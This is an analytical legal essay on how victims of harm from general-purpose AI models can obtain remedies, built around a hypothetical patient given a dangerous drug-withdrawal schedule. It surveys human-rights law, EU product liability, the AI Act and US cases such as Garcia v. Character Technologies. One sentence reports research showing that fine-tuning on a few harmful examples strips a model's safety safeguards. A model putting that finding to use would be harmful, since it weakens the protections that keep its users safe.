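# What an effective remedy means when harm comes from a general-purpose AI model

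## What the right to an effective remedy requires

The right to an effective remedy entitles people whose rights have been violated to take a complaint to an independent body, get a decision, and obtain real redress if the complaint is well founded. It appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and in the main treaties that followed, whose drafters were thinking mostly of violations by officials, such as those in police forces, prisons and ministries. Responsibility for harm from a general-purpose AI model is harder to assign, because one company trains the model on broad data and many others build it into products. Several companies are therefore usually involved when someone is harmed, and each can say that another is responsible.

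In a hypothetical case, a woman with epilepsy has had no seizures for three years and wants to stop her medication. Her clinic offers patients an app that answers questions about medicines. She asks it how to come off her anti-seizure drug, and it gives her a schedule that goes from a full dose to nothing in six days. Doctors normally reduce these drugs in steps over weeks or months, because fast withdrawal can cause seizures, including status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that can damage the brain or kill. She follows the schedule, and two days after the last tablet she has a long seizure and falls. She leaves hospital with a broken shoulder and memory problems that keep her from her job. Her only record is a screenshot of the schedule.

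Four organisations, which together make up the supply chain, contributed to that answer. The *model provider* trained a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. The *modifier* fine-tuned the model, meaning that it trained it further, on its own set of medical questions and answers. The *application maker* put the fine-tuned model inside an app, with written instructions, a store of medicine leaflets and an interface. The clinic is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the finished product to deal with people.

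(One awkward medical fact belongs to the case from the start. Some people relapse even when they withdraw slowly. In a randomised trial that a Medical Research Council study group published in *The Lancet* in 1991, about 41 percent of patients who tapered off slowly had another seizure within two years, against 22 percent of those who stayed on treatment. So all four organisations can reply that the seizure might have come anyway.)

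### The legal texts and whom they bind

The widest-reaching text is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which more than 170 states have joined. Under Article 2(3), each state undertakes to give victims of a violation an effective remedy, to have a competent authority decide their claims, and to enforce any remedy granted. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, added in its General Comment 31 (2004) that a state which provides no reparation has not met this duty, and that states must also protect people against abuses by private persons and companies. Neither the Covenant nor the comment gives the patient a claim she can file against a company. In the United States, she cannot sue the government under the Covenant either, because the Senate attached a declaration to the 1992 ratification that the Covenant's substantive articles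 are not self-executing, so American courts cannot apply them without further legislation.

Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees the right to an effective remedy in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and a large body of case law sets the tests for what counts as effective. The *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for officials from the Council's steering committee on human rights, collects these tests. A remedy must be available, accessible and affordable. It must work in practice as well as in law, deal with the substance of the complaint and be able to provide appropriate redress. The deciding body need not be a court (it can be an ombudsman, for example), but it must be independent and give the complainant procedural safeguards.

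Article 13 never applies alone. A claimant needs an arguable complaint under another article of the Convention, and a bad answer from an app does not obviously breach any of them. For medical injuries, the European Court of Human Rights has held that the Convention requires states to have an independent system that can establish what happened to a patient, in public or private care, and hold those responsible to account. The court's Grand Chamber restated this duty for deaths in *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), and the court has applied it to serious injuries under Article 8, on private life. Where nobody intended harm, a workable civil claim can be enough. If her country's courts gave the patient no such claim, she could eventually bring a case in Strasbourg, but only against the state. According to the Council of Europe handbook, the Convention imposes no direct obligations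 on businesses unless they carry out a public function.

The handbook says the court has given only limited guidance on AI so far. It warns that opaque systems, vast datasets, and "various upstream actors in the supply chain" can leave people unable to tell that anyone violated their rights, or who did.

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a tribunal, where Article 13 guarantees only a national authority. It also guarantees a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time, and legal aid for people who cannot get effective access to justice without it. But it protects only rights that come from EU law, and it binds the EU's institutions and the member states when they implement that law. It can still affect companies. In *Egenberger* (2018), a dispute between a job applicant and a church organisation, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can rely on Article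 47 against a private party, and that the national court must set aside national rules that stand in the way. The private party then loses the protection of those procedural rules, although the duty falls on the court.

The newest text is the first treaty on AI and human rights, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. Article 14 obliges each party to make accessible and effective remedies available for human-rights violations that result from activities in the lifecycle of AI systems. To support these remedies, parties must ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to affected people. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest decisions that the system made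 or substantially informed. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

Article 14 helps the patient less than it appears to. The duty applies only "to the extent remedies are required" by a state's existing international obligations, so the article adds supporting measures to remedies that states already owe and creates few new remedies. Its wording about contesting decisions fits a refused loan or benefit better than advice the patient chose to follow, though she might rely on the words about contesting "the use of the system itself", which apply where relevant and appropriate.

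The treaty is also not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. Each party may choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to them, Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures", and the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act. The AI Act is a safety regulation that lets people complain to authorities but gives them no right to compensation.

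### What companies should do

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies. They are not law, so no court can order a company to follow them as such. They are useful because they provide a vocabulary that both regulators and companies have adopted. The UN human rights office runs a project on technology companies called B-Tech. Its *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) applies the principles to the whole generative AI value chain, including developers of foundation models.

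How much a company should do depends on how it was involved. It may *cause* a harm by its own conduct, *contribute* to a harm alongside others, or be *directly linked* to one through a business relationship without having contributed. The UN B-Tech Project's *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021) applies this distinction to technology companies. Under Guiding Principle 22, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. A company that is only directly linked to the harm doesn't have this responsibility, but it should use whatever influence it has over the others involved.

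In the clinic case, a deployer that put an unchecked app in front of epilepsy patients has at least contributed to the harm. An application maker whose instructions let the app write withdrawal schedules probably has too. The model provider's role is harder to classify, and the provider has a strong incentive to describe itself as merely linked to the harm. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, made that position harder to defend in a 2017 comment on a discussion paper by a group of banks. He argued that contribution and linkage lie on a continuum, and that a company's place on it depends on how far it enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its precautions were. On that view, a provider has moved well towards contribution if it knew its model gave dangerous dosing advice and licensed it for medical use without a warning, but not if its terms forbade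 medical use and it enforced them.

Guiding Principle 31 contains eight criteria for complaint mechanisms outside the courts. The last applies to mechanisms that companies run themselves.

| Criterion | Meaning | For the injured patient |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users can trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | The people who sold the app do not judge the complaint |
| Accessible | Intended users know of it and get help with barriers | The app shows the route, and staff help a patient with memory problems |
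| Predictable | Steps, time frames and possible outcomes are clear | She learns at the start whether she can get money |
| Equitable | Complainants have reasonable access to information, advice and expertise | She gets the record of her conversation and someone who can read it |
| Transparent | Parties hear of progress, and outsiders can see how the mechanism performs | The clinic publishes complaint numbers and results |
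| Rights-compatible | Outcomes accord with international human rights | The offer matches the injury |
| A source of continuous learning | Lessons prevent further harm | The report reaches the companies that can fix the fault |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults users and seeks agreed solutions | Patient groups help to design the process |

Any well-run complaints office can meet most of these criteria. "Equitable" is the hardest to meet, because the clinic may not itself have the information the patient needs. The UN B-Tech Project qualifies the whole checklist by pointing out that the people affected are the best judges of whether a remedy is effective.

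The UN's Working Group on business and human rights, a panel of independent experts, addressed AI remedies in the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). Its main point is that remedy depends on transparency, because people cannot complain about an organisation's use of AI on them if they do not know about it. The Working Group wants notice both before deployment and when a system affects someone's rights. It found that harm is difficult to document and quantify, and that existing complaint bodies often lack money and enforcement powers. Its boldest recommendation is that states shift the burden of proof for AI-related harms to businesses and public authorities. It offers very little argument for this and does not discuss which business in a chain should carry the burden.

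The Working Group is more practical about contracts. A buyer can require its AI supplier to provide for remediation or cooperate in it, and to supply documentation that helps explain the system. In high-risk settings, the Working Group would put algorithmic transparency ahead of trade secrets. It concedes that one buyer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms and suggests that buyers act together, which seems right for a clinic negotiating with a large model provider. It cites Accenture's complaint procedure for AI as an example but doesn't report how many people have used it or what they got.

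The UN Human Rights Council report is limited by its scope. It deals with organisations that buy and use AI, focuses on "narrow" systems built for specific tasks, and does not directly cover development. Its advice therefore applies directly to the clinic, but to the model provider only through the clinic's contracts.

### Access and outcome

"Effective" covers both *access* and *outcome*, and a remedy can provide one without the other. Access is whether the person can get a decision at all, which depends on whether she can find the defendant, pay a lawyer and an expert, and file in time. Outcome is whether the decision repairs anything. Suppose the clinic's help desk replies within two days, apologises and refunds the price of the app. Access was excellent, but she still has a broken shoulder and no income. If the law entitles her to full compensation but an expert report on the model would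 cost more than she could recover, she lacks access. Outcome also fails if she wins a judgment for the full amount against an application maker with no assets and no insurance, because she cannot collect the money.

The European Court of Human Rights held in *Kudła v. Poland* (2000) that the effectiveness of a remedy does not depend on the certainty of a favourable result. A patient has had an effective remedy if she gets a fair hearing with the relevant evidence and loses because the seizure would have happened anyway, but not if she loses because nobody would show her the evidence.

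The *principle of effectiveness* in EU law addresses that difference. EU legislation often creates a right and leaves the procedure for enforcing it to national courts. Since *Rewe* (1976), the Court of Justice has limited that freedom. National procedure must treat a claim under EU law no less favourably than a similar domestic claim, and it must not make the EU right practically impossible or excessively difficult to use.

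In *W and Others v. Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the Court of Justice applied the principle to proof of defect and causation. A man had developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court held that a national court may find defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence, and that a rule requiring conclusive medical proof would breach the principle. It also held that national law could not presume causation automatically whenever certain facts were present. Courts can therefore use the principle to reject a standard of proof that is impossible to meet, but the claimant must still prove her case. The principle applies only where her right comes from EU law, which includes product liability claims but generally not ordinary national negligence claims.

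American law has no close counterpart. Many state constitutions promise a remedy for injuries, but the effect of these clauses varies considerably from state to state. The patient would depend mostly on her state's law of negligence and product liability.

### What the claimant has to prove

A claimant normally has to prove every element of a damages claim. In a *fault-based* claim, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused damage which the law recognises. In a *strict liability* claim over a product, she does not have to show fault. She must show that the product was defective (less safe than the law or the public is entitled to expect) and that the defect caused damage. She might bring a fault-based claim against the clinic, arguing that a careful clinic would have tested the app on dangerous questions. Against the application maker, she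 might bring a strict liability claim, arguing that a medicines app which writes a six-day withdrawal schedule is defective, however much care the maker took.

The *standard of proof* is how convinced the court must be. In England and in most American civil cases, the claimant has to show that each disputed fact is more likely than not, which lawyers often express as a probability above 50 percent. Germany's standard is formally higher. Under section 286 of its Code of Civil Procedure, the judge must be personally convinced, firmly enough to set reasonable doubt aside but without having to rule it out completely. The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence falls short of the standard, which by default is the claimant.

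The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen emphasised an odd consequence of the 50 percent reading in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Suppose the patient persuades the court to 60 percent that the app was defective and, independently, to 60 percent that the schedule caused her seizure. She has proved both elements, yet the probability that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Courts mostly accept this and assess each element separately, which favours claimants but can also defeat their claims. If she reaches 95 percent on defect but 45 percent on causation, she ordinarily recovers nothing. The relapse figures from the 1991 trial will weaken her case most on causation.

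She also has to meet the standard with only a screenshot, while the four organisations hold any other evidence. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives that aimed to make such claims easier to prove. The EU adopted one, a revised Product Liability Directive for strict liability claims, in 2024. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the other, an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, in 2025.

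## Which company in the supply chain must answer

The injured patient knows the name of only one of the four organisations, her clinic. European and American law both let her sue the other three, though the legal basis varies by company. Much depends on what each one controlled and could foresee.

### The clinic

The clinic chose the app, decided which patients would get it, and could have asked a nurse to check the answers. It has no control over the model and probably never saw the application maker's instructions. But it can foresee more than anyone else in the chain, because it knows which of its patients have epilepsy, and any doctor there could have guessed that some of them would ask about stopping their tablets. A fault-based claim is therefore the natural one to bring against it.

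The clinic probably could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the app gave the advice. Air Canada made a similar argument before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and lost. In November 2022 the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. It suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply. Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot to win his claim. The decision binds no other court, but it rests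 on the persuasive reasoning that a company is responsible for what is on its website, whether a person or a program wrote it.

However, his loss was small and easy to prove. The patient has a serious injury, and she may not be able to show that the clinic was careless, especially if the application maker had assured it that the app was safe. If she can't, she needs a defendant whose liability does not depend on fault.

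### The application maker and its suppliers in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, imposes that kind of liability in the EU. It covers products launched on or after 9 December 2026; a correction in May 2026 added that first day. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers never settled whether it covered software. Under the new directive, software is a product even when customers only reach it through the cloud. Information is not a product, so the application maker may argue that the patient is complaining about bad information. She can reply that her complaint is about the software that produced it.

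Article 8 lists who is liable, starting with the manufacturer, which means anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. The application maker clearly qualifies. It controls the instructions, the store of leaflets, the interface and the choice of model, and it can foresee dosing questions because the app is meant to answer questions about medicines. It is also liable for defective components that it built in, so it cannot escape liability by proving that the model was the source of the defect. A clinic that puts its own logo on the app risks becoming a manufacturer too.

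The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer if the component made the finished product defective, so the patient could claim against the model provider on that basis. Article 11 has a defence for component makers, under which the provider is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. If the application maker had told the model to answer every question with a day-by-day plan, the provider would cite that design choice in its defence.

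The provider will find it harder to argue that the model was not defective when it was first released. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably appeared later, but not if the defect comes from software within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A provider that runs the model on its own servers and updates it every few weeks has that ability, but one that published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) two years ago may not.

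Where two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 of the directive makes them liable *jointly and severally*. The claimant can collect the whole sum from any of them, and the company that pays can then seek repayment (*recourse*) from the others under national law. Suppose a court awards the patient €400,000 and finds both the application maker and the model provider liable. She can collect all of it from the provider, which must then recover what it can from the application maker. This protects her from having to wait for her money while the companies dispute their shares.

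The European Union exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for anyone to use is therefore not liable. If an application maker then builds that model into a commercial app, the application maker alone is liable for the model's defects. The recitals, which are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, keep the exemption narrow. They treat software as commercial if it is supplied for a price, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. The hard case is a company that gives away a model's weights to win customers for its paid services, which looks commercial. Many such models also come with licences that forbid certain uses, which fits badly with the recitals' description of software that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute.

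### The modifier

The modifier controls its own training data and tests. It knew that its model was for medical questions, which the model provider may not have known. It should also know that fine-tuning can damage the original model's safety behaviour. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its safeguards, and that even harmless training data weakened them somewhat. A modifier therefore has little excuse for not testing a model again after fine-tuning it.

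Under Article 8(2), someone who *substantially modifies* a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. If product safety rules define a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk. Fine-tuning that turned a cautious general model into one that writes six-day withdrawal schedules would probably meet this test, unless the provider had foreseen medical fine-tuning. The modifier can still avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it didn't touch. This is easier to prove for a car than for a model, because fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout a model and it isn't clear what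 an untouched part would be.

The words "outside the original manufacturer's control" may matter even more, because the directive counts a modification as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Model providers that sell fine-tuning as a service seem to consent to the modifications their customers make with it. On that reading, the provider remains liable for the modified model and cannot argue in its defence that the defect arose later. The modifier is also liable, as the maker of a component, if the component it developed is defective. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

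The EU's AI Act also assigns roles, and defendants will cite them. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

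Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that threshold. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 150 million tokens would then take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10⁸ = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/37,000 of the threshold.

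So the modifier in the clinic case almost certainly does not become a model provider under the AI Act. It may well be a manufacturer under the liability directive, because the test there is whether the change made the product more dangerous, and a change that uses little computing can do that. The directive takes its idea of a substantial modification from safety rules where they exist, so a modifier could argue that the one-third guideline is such a rule. That argument seems weak, because the guideline is about who must document a model and deal with regulators, is not binding, and doesn't define substantial modification. Politicians have noticed the mismatch between the two laws. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI value chain and the case for new liability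 rules.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), decided by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the fullest US ruling on whether a claimant can pursue a claim against companies other than the application maker. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within months and believed he was in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that chatbot. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. When the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim.

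The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would rule out product liability. American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and they have rejected strict liability claims over video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* on that ground. But Garcia had also complained about the app's design. It did not check users' ages or let them report problems or screen out indecent content, and its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering. Judge Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The clinic's patient would do well to frame her case the same way, as a complaint about an app with no check on withdrawal schedules and no hand-off to a pharmacist.

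The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech at all. The defendants had relied on analogies to video games and social media without explaining why words from a language model express anything. In a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman called the judge's position plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. He also thinks the line between an app's design and its content is illusory, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app does. The patient's case shows the difficulty, since the six-day schedule is both a string of words and what a safe design would have prevented.

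Garcia based her case against Google, which had not made the app, on its history with Character.AI's founders and their company. The founders had built a language model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google declined to release it on safety grounds, and they left to start their own company. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised chips, and Garcia said the product would not have existed without them. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal for a licence to the company's model and rehired the founders.

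Judge Conway allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the startup and worked closely with it on infrastructure. It would not have been enough, she said, to allege only that the startup had used technology similar to what Google had published, because Google would then have supplied no component. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the startup's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. Garcia's evidence of that knowledge was to be Google's internal research into the dangers of its models. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

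Google rejected the whole theory, saying that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury heard the case. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). That leaves one trial judge's view of untested allegations, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

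### When a component supplier is liable

The ordinary American rule favours suppliers. Judge Conway took it from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. A component supplier is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. If the component was not defective, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Ordinary collaboration does not count as substantial participation. In a case that Judge Conway distinguished, the court found no substantial participation even though the company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn.

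The rule exists because a supplier of something with many uses cannot check what every customer does with it. The rule can be hard on injured people, as the litigation over jaw implants in the 1990s shows. A small company, Vitek, made implants coated with Teflon, which broke down in patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had sold it the raw material. DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use and that Vitek would have to rely on its own medical judgment. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that DuPont was not liable, because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and Vitek had designed the implant.

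A model provider would want to be treated like DuPont. The comparison is fair if the model gives sensible advice about tapering and the fault came from the fine-tuning or the app's instructions. It fails if the model itself readily writes dangerous schedules, because then the component is defective. It is also weaker if the provider is more involved, for instance by sending engineers to help build the medical app. It is less clear whether running the model on its own servers counts as that kind of involvement. In Garcia, Judge Conway relied partly on Google's computing services, but she stressed in the aiding-and-abetting part of the ruling that Google had tailored them to the startup's needs. The modifier has a weaker defense than the provider because it made its component only for medical questions.

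Goldman read the ruling more broadly and feared that any company offering a model for others to build on could become strictly liable for whatever those others built. Providers might then stop licensing their models and sell only their own products. The ruling doesn't go that far, given how much involvement Garcia had alleged, but a court that dropped the participation requirement would give providers that incentive.

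### Suing the vendor as an agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He sued only Workday. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the case's survival to American employment discrimination laws, which define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let claims of *disparate impact* (a neutral practice that hits a protected group harder) go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria by rote.

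An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer can't inspect Workday's proprietary rules. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Chang also argues that the theory should survive the Trump administration's withdrawal of federal guidance on AI in hiring, because it rests on the common law of agency and the words of the statute.

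The case is still open. In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that a June 2026 ruling let claims under California law proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday moved on 10 November to decertify the collective and opposed certification of wider classes, describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The court will hear the decertification motion on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

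The patient cannot use this theory directly, because Mobley relied on a statute that put agents under the same duties as employers, and negligence law has no equivalent. Judge Lin's reasoning may still help the patient, because an app that writes a dosing schedule, unlike a database of leaflets, is doing part of the clinic's job.

### Negligence in building the model

That leaves ordinary negligence claims against the model provider. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis of tort liability for developing and releasing these models. Many earlier scholars preferred strict liability, but they were often writing about self-driving cars and medical devices. A general-purpose model can act as a speaker, a tool or an agent in almost any field, and negligence is flexible enough to cover all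 these uses. Negligence also takes better account of the benefits to other people that developers aren't paid for. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused but earned only part of the value it created, it might hold back models worth releasing.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. Courts would allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also adopt a *malfunction doctrine*, under which a claimant could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of the safe performance people may expect. The doctrine could plausibly cover the six-day schedule, which would spare the patient an inquiry into how the provider trained its model.

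Negligence law requires the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the particular customer, so a provider can be liable even though, as providers object, it cannot foresee every use. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found a duty of care because the defendants had released a product with a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. People often ask chatbots about medicines, and a provider can test its model on the drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly. It often can't see the application maker's leaflets or the effect of someone else's fine-tuning. A provider that tested its model, warned its customers about the remaining risks and acted on reports of trouble should win a negligence case, even if the patient's injury is terrible.

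A worse problem, which Ramakrishnan concedes, is that developers know more than anyone about the risks of their models, and the threat of liability discourages them from looking for those risks and publishing what they find. *Garcia* gives them reason to worry, because Google's internal safety research made the allegation of actual knowledge plausible. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law cannot govern this field alone, and that government bodies or neutral experts must have the power to check that developers investigate the dangers.

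### Contracts, empty pockets and companies abroad

Each company in the chain has a contract with the next, and these contracts often cap the supplier's liability or make the customer promise to cover the supplier's losses. Such terms determine who ultimately pays, but they generally do not bind the patient, who never signed them. The app's terms of use are a greater threat to her claim, but under Article 15 of the directive, no contract or national law can exclude or limit a company's liability to an injured person, even through a financial cap. American courts usually reach a similar result for physical injuries from products, and in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963) California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign.

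People who lose only money have less protection. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent, and points out that the directive covers injury but not purely financial loss. The patient's lost wages are still covered because they result from her injury.

EU law expressly allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to seek recourse from that company if the software turns out to be defective. The rule is meant to protect small developers, and the injured person can still sue them. If the company that modified the model is a startup of 20 people, the application maker may have signed such a waiver and would then bear the startup's share of the compensation itself.

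Joint and several liability matters most when a liable company is insolvent. If the application maker has gone bankrupt without insurance, an EU claimant can still collect full compensation from a liable model provider. Many American states have abolished or restricted this rule (Florida did so for most negligence cases in 2006), so claimants there may be unable to recover a bankrupt company's share. If no liable party can pay, the EU directive allows member states to compensate victims from a special fund, preferably one not financed with public money, but does not require them to set one up.

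A model provider is also quite likely to be in another country. For a manufacturer outside the EU, Article 8 adds the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative to the list of defendants, and a logistics company if there is neither. These rules suit physical goods, but a provider that sells access to its model directly over the internet may have no importer. However, the AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The directive's wording could make that representative liable for a defective model, though it might not have the money to pay damages. In the United States, the obstacle is jurisdiction. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a man injured in New Jersey could not sue a British manufacturer there, because it had sold its machines through an American distributor and had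 not targeted the state. A foreign provider whose model reaches users through another company's app would make the same argument.

An EU claimant who cannot identify any liable company within the Union can also ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. If the distributor fails to do so within a month, it becomes liable itself. A clinic that supplies an app to its patients in the course of a commercial activity is arguably a distributor, even if the app is free, so the patient should write to the clinic early. She has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company she wants to hold liable. If the application maker does not disclose whose model it used, the three-year period for suing the model provider may not have started.

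## Which harms count, and when a model is defective

Article 6 of the revised Product Liability Directive (the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024)) clearly covers a broken shoulder, which is a personal injury. It also covers death, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. A claimant who suffers any of these harms can recover all the resulting financial loss, including medical bills. Whether she can also recover money for pain and suffering depends on national law.

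Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The recitals describe this as certified damage that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. Depression that a psychiatrist diagnoses after the seizure would qualify, but a few weeks of fear probably would not.

The property rules exclude the defective product itself and anything the owner uses only for work, so a laptop used for both work and private life is covered. The data rules are stricter because the recitals exclude data with any professional use. If an AI agent wiped a freelancer's hard drive, the directive would cover the family photographs but not the invoices. It would not cover the photographs either if a free backup existed.

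Article 6 of the directive that replaced the 1985 one sets no minimum value for property damage, though secondary sources disagree about whether a minimum applies. The 1985 directive excluded the first 500 ecus (the ecu was the euro's predecessor). The EU also dropped an option that let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical items at 70 million ecus. Such a cap could have mattered for AI because every copy of a model has the same faults.

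### What the directive leaves out

Under the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. Article 6 does not list damage to reputation either. Member states may not add to the directive's list, but they can compensate these harms under other laws.

| Harm | Other routes in the EU | Other routes in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost without injury or damage | Contract, consumer law, some national negligence law | Contract, negligent misrepresentation, consumer statutes |
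| Discrimination | National laws under the EU equality directives | Civil rights statutes, such as those in the Workday case |
| Misuse of personal data | Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers non-material damage | State privacy laws, some federal statutes |
| False statements about a person | National defamation law, and the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate | State defamation law |
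| Business property or data | Contract, national negligence law | Contract, negligence |

American product liability has similar gaps, and some states recognise less psychological harm than the EU does. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court dismissed claims over gambling addiction because New York product liability law requires a physical injury.

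Courts have so far applied defamation law to language models more than any other area of law. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. It produced a fictitious accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

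The court gave three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT invents things and had seen repeated warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not proved either negligence or the "actual malice" (knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth) that a public figure must show. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) thought the case was too weak to offer more than limited guidance, which seems right. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed the chatbot would have a much better claim.

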